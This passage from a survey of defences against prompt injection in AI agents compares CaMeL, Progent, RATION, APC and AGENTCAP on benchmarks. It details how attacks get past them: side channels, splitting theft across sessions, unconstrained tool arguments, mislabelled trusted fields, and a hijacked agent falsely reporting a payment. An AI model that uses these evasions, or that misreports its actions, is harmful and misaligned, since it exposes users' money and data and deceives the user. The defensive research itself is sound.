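| RATION | 0.0%, 76.9% | 1.4%, 57.3% | 16.5%, 69.1% |

CaMeL and Progent stop nearly all attacks on AgentDyn, where agents must change their plans along the way, but the agents also complete almost none of the tasks. On DTap the agents remain useful, but the two defences stop only about a fifth to a quarter of the attacks that would otherwise succeed. RATION's developers ran these tests on competing defences, so the exact gaps deserve some caution. Progent's developers reported an attack success rate of 1.0% on AgentDojo, compared with 7.1% in the tests by RATION's developers.

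Li and colleagues, who built AgentDyn, got similar results on it when they ran a standard attack against GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With Progent, attacks succeeded at most 1.7% of the time, compared with 12% to 38% without a defence. But under attack the agents completed only 6% to 16% of tasks, down from more than 55%. Agents have about 33 tools on average in an AgentDyn task, compared with about 20 in AgentDojo, and Progent's policy-writing model had trouble identifying which to allow. Its mistakes accumulated over long tasks until the rules blocked almost every useful tool.

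With CaMeL the agents completed no tasks, so its zero means even less: a switched-off agent would have scored the same.

### Assuming the hijack has already happened

In most of these tests, the model first has to follow a planted instruction, so the result depends on both the model and the authorization layer. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) removed the dependence on the model by inserting the attacker's call after the agent's first legitimate tool call in an AgentDojo task, as if the model had made it. This matches the cautious assumption that the attacker fully controls the agent once it is hijacked.

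Muruaga's Agentic Principal Chain (APC) is a gateway between the agent and its tools. It records which kinds of action the agent has taken in the session and refuses any action that would complete a forbidden combination, such as reading confidential documents and then writing to an outside address. It also compares each action with a task description fixed before the session starts.

| Attack | Success without APC | Success with APC |
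|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, sending out data or money | 75–100%, depending on the environment | 0% |
| AgentDojo, destroying data | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| AgentDojo, manipulating records | 90.5% | 12.1% |
| InjecAgent, stealing data | 100% | 0% |
| InjecAgent, direct harm | 100% | 60.4% |

The zeros here are stronger evidence than zeros from a test in which the model might have ignored the attack. But the high figure for direct harm is just as important. Most direct harm takes a single call of a kind the task permits, and APC doesn't check whether the call's arguments make sense. In the AgentDojo tests, 14 of the 18 successful attacks looked like part of the task at the level APC checks. Twelve of them added a calendar event during a task that also required the agent to write something.

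APC reduced the share of tasks completed by 8.6 percentage points when a simulated person could approve sensitive actions, and by 13.9 when nobody could. The test attack was a fixed call inserted at a fixed moment, whereas a real attacker could spread the attack over many calls or change it after a refusal.

Muruaga also ran Progent with handwritten policies. No attack succeeded, and Progent completed slightly more tasks than APC. This suggests that Progent's low completion rate in the comparison with AGENTCAP was due more to GPT-4o's policies than to Progent's design.

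### Measuring what a system leaves possible

All these rates count harmful effects that occurred. Zhou and Zhang propose a benchmark to also cover the unauthorized effects that remain possible. Each task would come with an explicit grant, and the test would check every recorded effect against it, whichever plan the agent chose. The score would distinguish blocked forbidden attempts from successful ones and count legitimate actions that the system refused. The test would also withdraw approvals, delay replies and let agents work at the same time, because a smooth run doesn't expose failures in those situations.

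Suppose two assistants both read the March invoice and ignore the white text, so each has an attack success rate of zero. One has the original bank token, good for 10,000 euros a day to anyone. The other's token allows only one payment of 1,200 euros to supplier A. The difference lies in

A(t) \ G,

the effects that the credentials permit but the user didn't grant. For the assistant with the broad token, this set includes a payment to every account in the world. For the other assistant, it contains no payments at all. Simply counting the effects would treat a stray calendar entry and a bank transfer alike, so a useful score would need weights, such as the most money an attacker could move.

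AGENTCAP's developers have built a program that reads a policy before anyone uses it and works out which permissions an agent could hold together. For a customer-service policy with eight permissions, it checked all 28 pairs and found none that combined access to sensitive data with a way to send data out of the company. It also found that two conflicting rules made the permission to delete a customer impossible to obtain.

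Such a program can analyse only the effects that the policy describes. It would probably have approved the narrow GitHub permissions of Cline's report-sorting agent, because the attack could reach the software publishing process through shared files. Testers therefore need to examine the actual effects and try incomplete policies. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) does both, comparing types of defence against the same attacker while varying how much the policy covers.

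### False answers

Some harm gets past an authorization layer even when the layer applies its policy perfectly. In the internet bill case, the attacker only wanted the agent to say something false, so the layer had no forbidden tool call to refuse. In the invoice case, the hijacked agent could skip the payment and tell the user that it had paid supplier A.

Trusted software can help by showing the user important facts directly. If the bank's own confirmation normally appears on the screen, the user will notice when it is missing. This works for amounts, dates and payment records, which a service can report in a fixed form, but not for a summary of a long contract or a recommendation between two products, where the user wants the model's judgement.

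### Misuse within the grant

Du and colleagues give the example of an agent that is allowed to restart a service when it fails. An attacker plants a log entry that causes the agent to restart the service repeatedly, so nobody can use it. The user authorized restarts, and each one is the same as a legitimate restart.

A limit on the number of restarts would stop this, if somebody knows what number is reasonable. RATION estimates such limits from earlier tasks, by default setting each one so that 95% of normal runs stay within it. But when an agent exceeds the limit, RATION only prompts it to reconsider, and then raises the limit by half. A confused agent may give up, but a hijacked agent can propose the same call again. A hard limit would stop the hijacked agent, but also the occasional legitimate task that needs more steps than usual.

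Limiting the number of actions doesn't help when a single permitted action does the damage. For example, an agent that has to send receipts to the user's accountant could, if hijacked, send an insulting message in the user's name. Software could prevent this by attaching each receipt to a standard text, so that the model writes none of the message. That works for receipts, but a user who wants help with correspondence needs the agent to write freely.

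### Arguments without a rule

A policy for the bank's payment tool might fix the payee and the amount but not restrict the option to repeat the payment every month. The hijacked agent could then turn a payment of 1,200 euros into a standing order, and every check would pass. Supplier A would profit if it had planted the text.

The safest response is to refuse any argument that has no rule. Somebody then has to write a rule for every option of every tool, and update the rules when a tool gains an option. If a model writes the rules, they may be too strict, as GPT-4o's were with Progent. Requiring complete rules only for tools that move money, delete data or send information out would take less work, but leave more risk in the other tools.

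### Fields trusted by mistake

Provenance checks depend on correct labels. A bank's list of past payments is mostly the bank's own data, but the sender of each payment writes its reference line. If a developer labels the whole list as trusted, an account number in a reference line can pass as a trusted payee.

Developers can treat every unlabelled field as untrusted, so that a forgotten label causes a refusal instead of a theft. This doesn't protect against wrong labels, and each unnecessary refusal gives a busy developer a reason to mark the entire source as trusted. Du and colleagues' method of restoring a trusted copy works well for text that shouldn't change, such as tool descriptions, but somebody has to check the copy first and check again whenever the tool's provider releases a legitimate update.

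### Side channels

CaMeL's interpreter tracks where values go, but an observer can sometimes learn a private value without receiving it. Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL's developers demonstrated two such leaks in their own system. One works through an indirect dependency, where private data influences an action that somebody else can see. Suppose a program emails the user's accountant only if the mailbox contains a letter from a hospital. Even if the message contains nothing private, the accountant learns from its arrival that the letter exists.

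The other leak uses an error that the attacker triggers. If private data determines whether the program stops or continues, anyone who can see the next action learns something about the data. CaMeL's developers also discuss timing leaks, which their implementation reduces.

Each yes-or-no signal reveals at most one bit, so copying a mailbox this way would take a very long time. But a six-digit login code contains only about 20 bits, so it could leak in as few as 20 signals.

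An interpreter can treat a condition as one of the sources of everything that depends on it. In the hospital example, the message would then count as private and the interpreter would hold it back. This rule would also block many legitimate programs that make decisions based on private data. Tracking every such influence also makes the interpreter larger and harder to verify, which weakens the main argument for trusting it.

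### Harmful sequences of permitted actions

Reading the mailbox and sending a message are both ordinary actions, but together they can leak the mailbox. Muruaga proved that APC prevents every such harmful outcome if each one requires some pair of actions, the list forbids that pair, and the gateway processes actions one at a time.

The list of pairs has to be complete, which is hard to guarantee. When Muruaga removed one pair from the list for InjecAgent, successful data theft rose from 0% to 39.9%. Rules about pairs also miss longer routes, such as reading a document, copying it into a file and sending that file to a colleague. APC blocks this route with a rule for the three-step sequence, but someone has to anticipate the sequence to write the rule.

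Muruaga designed 24 attack variants with full knowledge of APC, and APC blocked 23 of them. The other succeeded by reading the data in one session and sending it in the next, because APC starts a new record for each session. A permanent record would stop this attack, but an agent that read a confidential file on Monday might then be unable to write to a customer on Tuesday.

The invoice task requires the agent to read the mailbox and write to an accountant outside the company, a combination that APC might forbid. APC can lift a ban on a pair of actions when the task description, fixed in advance, authorizes both. This exception lets the agent send the receipt, but would also let it forward the mailbox to the attacker unless another rule limits the recipient to the accountant.
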